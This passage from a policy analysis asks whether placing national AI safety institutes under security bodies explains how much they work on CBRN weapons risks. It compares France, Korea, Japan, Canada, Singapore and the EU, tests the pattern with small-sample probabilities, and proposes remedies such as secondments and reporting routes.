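| EU | European Commission, in its digital department | European Commission | 3 | 0 |

France, Canada and Singapore fit the argument that placement matters. France has a security body in charge and a high score, while the other two have neither. But Korea and the EU score as high as France without such a body, and Japan scores low despite having four security and foreign policy bodies on its council.

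Distance from a ministry doesn't predict the institutes' scores either. Canada's and the EU's are both inside a government department, but Canada's has the lowest possible score and the EU's has the highest. Scores vary just as much among the institutes outside a ministry.

Korea is the most informative exception because its placement would not predict how it gained its weapons expertise. Both workshops with American specialists took place before the first report of biological tests, which suggests that this help led to the tests, although the institute may have begun testing earlier. Korea in effect relied on another country's security ministry. Counting that as support for the theory would mean that an institute's place in its own government matters less than whom it can work with.

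Seats on Japan's council can't alone explain why chemical and biological weapons were added to the roadmap. The council had existed for two years before the roadmap included them, and by then the prime minister had ordered an expansion and funding had followed.

Timing also complicates France's case. The public evidence of CBRN work appeared almost two years after the SGDSN began helping to steer INESIA, so the institute may just have followed the general turn towards security risks that Yoo reported in 2025.

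The ratings for diplomatic ties are even weaker evidence. Japan and France each scored 1 because of their institutes' placement, so it would be circular to say that placement predicts those scores.

### What six cases can show

With only one security-steered institute among the six, France's, this test cannot meet the usual standard for statistical significance. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce no more than one time in 20. The strongest result for the theory would be France alone scoring highest on weapons work. If placement made no difference and the six scores were assigned at random, that would still happen one time in six, or about 17% of the time.

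Counting Japan as a second such institute strengthens the evidence, but not enough to rule out chance. There are 15 ways to choose two institutes from six (6 × 5 ÷ 2), so the probability that those two would get the top two scores by chance is one in 15, or about 7%.

The actual scores are much less impressive. Three of the six institutes have a 3, so a randomly chosen institute would match France's score half the time. With Japan included, the security group's scores add up to 4. A random pair would do at least as well 40% of the time, because six of the 15 possible pairs add up to 4 or more. Any two of France, Korea and the EU add up to 6, and Japan with any one of them adds up to 4.

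The pattern remains weak even if some ratings are changed. Without one news report, Korea would drop to a 2, France would share the top score with only the EU, and the chance would be one in three. If the EU also dropped to a 2 because its contractors had not yet finished a test, France alone would have the top score and the chance would be one in six again. If only France's score dropped to a 2, the chance would still be one in two.

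More cases would allow a stronger test. With three security-steered institutes among six, a perfect split would have exactly a one in 20 probability of occurring by chance. With two among seven, the probability would be one in 21, so Germany's planned institute could make a difference if a security body steers it. But a perfect split requires the security-steered institutes to outscore all the others, which is impossible on this scale while Korea and the EU have the maximum score.

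None of this shows that placement has no effect, because the test could not have detected one. The calculation also treats the six institutes as independent, although they share methods and meet in the same Network.

The individual cases are more informative than the probabilities because one counterexample is enough to disprove some claims. Korea and the EU each show that an institute can work on weapons risks without a security body in charge. Unless Japan's institute did such work in secret, its first two years show that giving security officials seats doesn't reliably lead to it. A security body may still make weapons work more likely, or better.

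### Other explanations

Korea's case makes alliance with the United States look like a promising predictor of attention to weapons risks. The State Department had a reason to get involved, since J-AISI lists it as a joint leader, with the Commerce Department and the US standards agency, of American policy on AI safety. American priorities also seem to have influenced the exchanges. Korea AISI says the Livermore workshop included work on benchmarks for countering censorship, which sounds more like a concern of the State Department than of a Korean electronics laboratory.

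But Canada and Japan are also close American allies, and they score 0 and 1. An alliance may make this kind of help possible, but someone in Washington or Seoul still had to organise it. The public accounts don't explain why the State Department chose Korea.

A hostile nuclear neighbour might also make a government pay more attention to weapons risks, but this would not explain a difference between Korea's and Japan's scores, because both countries face North Korea. The threat is also less relevant to AI misuse, because a state with its own weapons scientists has less use for a commercial chatbot than an individual or a small group does. When Korea AISI described the second exchange, it singled out the biological discussions and did not mention North Korea.

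Whether a country has its own developers of advanced models fits the scores somewhat better. France and the EU have Mistral, and Korea has Kakao and a national project to build its own models. A government might feel more responsible for a dangerous model if a local company built it, and might find it easier to arrange access. But Canada has Cohere, which has an agreement with the Canadian institute, and Japan also has companies that build language models. Easy access doesn't explain Korea either, since its institute had evaluated none of its 42 models before release.

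An institute's budget doesn't predict its score well. Korea's institute scores higher than Japan's with roughly a ninth of the budget, although much of Japan's money arrived only recently. The EU's CBRN contract is probably worth a few million euros at most, and any of these governments could afford to commission a first set of tests. A bigger budget buys more tests, newer computers and studies with human participants, none of which raises an institute's score on this scale. If the scale measured the quality or amount of work, budgets would probably predict the scores much better.

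Legal powers explain the EU's score quite well. The AI Office has to judge whether companies have assessed CBRN risks properly, so it needs thresholds and tests of its own. That reasoning doesn't apply to France or Korea, whose institutes are not regulators.

The causation could also run the other way if a government that already worries about weapons chooses a security body to run its institute. France shows little sign of this. Weapons were not among INESIA's first missions, and the SGDSN's authority over ANSSI, one of the institute's four members, could by itself explain why the SGDSN helps to steer it. According to Bertin, the strategic objective that covers AI and CBRN was absent from the 2022 national review and added in the latest one. The objective is mainly about helping French research keep up with rivals and protecting it from them. Germany may become a better example of reverse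 causation, because its National Security Council decided to create an institute before anyone had settled where to put it.

The UK and US institutes provide a comparison from outside the six. Both have civilian hosts and have run or commissioned tests for biological risks, so they would also score 3. They have far better access to the leading AI companies than most of the six, which suggests that access matters more than having a security host.

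No single explanation accounts for all six scores. The three institutes that scored 3 did so for different reasons. Korea had American partners, the EU had a law to enforce, and France had the SGDSN, though its influence on the CBRN work is hard to prove. In Canada and Singapore, nobody responsible for weapons risks seems to have asked the institute for anything.

### The case for a civilian host

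A civilian institute can recruit AI researchers more easily than a defence agency can. CSIS noted in 2024 that institutes were hiring technical staff and opening offices in cities such as San Francisco, where many AI researchers already live. Researchers who want to publish, or who lack the citizenship needed for a security clearance, may not consider working for a defence agency.

Weapons work also needs chemists and biologists, and many of those with the right experience are in defence laboratories. A civilian host doesn't guarantee good pay, as Japan's institute has found.

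Openness is another advantage, but the most sensitive CBRN results will stay secret wherever the institute sits. The advantage therefore applies mainly to methods, which a security body could also publish.

The strongest argument for placing an institute in a civilian agency is probably that companies are more willing to cooperate with one. Before the Bletchley summit, companies typically briefed officials on the risks of their own models. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) describes how participating companies then committed to independent testing of their latest models. The US institute, part of a civilian standards agency, had more than 200 organisations in its research consortium in 2024. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a letter asking Congress to establish it in law. An intelligence agency seems unlikely to attract as much enthusiasm.

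Araujo and colleagues report critics' concern that closeness to industry might affect the institutes' impartiality. Companies may also be more willing to work with security officials than the argument assumes, since some were evidently willing to discuss testing for national security purposes. Money Today reports that in August 2026 the White House discussed a plan with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta to test models for cyberattack abilities. Companies would have given government testers up to 30 days with their most sensitive closed models before release. The plan would have left out models that anyone can download.

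### The case for a security host

A security body can put people who know about models in touch with people who know about weapons, such as Bertin's unit in France. It can also pass urgent findings to officials who are used to handling secrets.

A civilian institute can get much of this by borrowing specialists. That may be slower, and it depends on goodwill, since an agency can find reasons not to lend its best people. Zegart's history suggests this is a real problem. But an institute inside a security body also faces rivalry, because other security agencies may see it as part of a competitor and withhold information.

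The other argument is that a security host would be less likely to let customers' worries draw attention away from rare but terrible risks. Agencies tend to listen to their users and clients, as the Norwegian surveys found and Japan's guides for companies illustrate.

However, a security host has its own distractions, mainly cybersecurity. Japan's security ministries sent cyber officials to the institute's council, and INESIA's first detailed security results were on cyberattacks. Cyber incidents happen constantly and chemical attacks very rarely, so an agency that responds to daily events will naturally spend more time on cyber incidents. An institute moved into the security services could easily become a second cybersecurity agency.

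On balance, most governments seem better off placing the institute in a civilian part of government, with reliable help from weapons specialists. This helps the institute keep AI companies' cooperation and its own AI researchers, which are harder to replace than a few days of a chemist's time. The arrangement fails if the specialists don't provide that help in practice.

### Cheaper remedies than moving an institute

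Moving an institute would be slow, and its staff might leave. Egeberg and Trondal (2020), in *The Organizational Basis for Public Governance*, warn that existing arrangements can be hard to change, and that redesign is harder in complex systems such as the EU than in a single ministry. Governments can change how an institute works without moving it. Of the three American bodies in Zegart's book, only the National Security Council overcame its poor design, after several presidents used loopholes in the law to reinvent its staff.

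Secondments are the quickest way to bring in weapons expertise. A biologist from a defence laboratory could spend a year at the institute writing test questions, then take an understanding of AI models back to the laboratory. Japan is already asking ministries for secondments, though mostly for other work. The weakness is that secondees eventually leave. People also adapt to the unit they join, so the institute should give secondees a specific weapons task from the start, or they may end up working on corporate guides instead.

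An institute needs only a few staff cleared to read classified material, and a secure place to read it. They could check whether an unclassified test covers the right steps without telling their colleagues why. This would be especially useful in Korea and Canada. It would be more awkward for Singapore's university centre, which might do better to have a cleared official at IMDA deal with the defence laboratories. Clearances are of little use, though, unless an agency agrees to share classified material with the institute.

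A foreign ministry seat on the institute's council is easy to arrange, but Japan's experience shows that it may achieve little. It would work better if the ministry had to send someone from its disarmament department and the council had to discuss weapons at least once a year. Egeberg and Trondal's 2009 study found that agency staff paid more attention to political leaders when the parent ministry had more capacity to follow their work, so a diplomat whose job includes reading the institute's results would probably do more than a senior colleague who attends a meeting every few months.

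The most useful remedy is a standing reporting route, which would specify what kinds of findings the testers must report, to whom and how quickly, and who must then decide what to do. Unlike a seat or a secondment, it doesn't depend on the right person being present. A government could write one in a few pages. The hard part would be agreeing in advance which results are serious enough to report, and getting companies to accept that their confidential test results may be shared outside the institute.

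France's economic security committee, which the head of the SGDSN chairs, is a partial model for a group that could review findings about AI models. Eight ministries and the national intelligence coordinator take part. The committee meets in full twice a year, and three or four times a year in a smaller format for specific cases, such as a threat to one company. The economy ministry directorate that helps steer INESIA has a service that recorded 750 economic security alerts in 2025, so some of the directorate's staff routinely handle sensitive warnings. The AI group could also have a named contact for findings that can't wait months for the next meeting.

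Japan may be moving in the same direction. The Cabinet Office says in its July plan that it wants the institute to help build a capability for "information sharing in times of crisis", and that it wants to collect evaluation findings and incident reports at the AI Strategic Headquarters. The plan doesn't specify which findings about weapons the institute must pass on, or whether the foreign ministry's disarmament officials would receive them.
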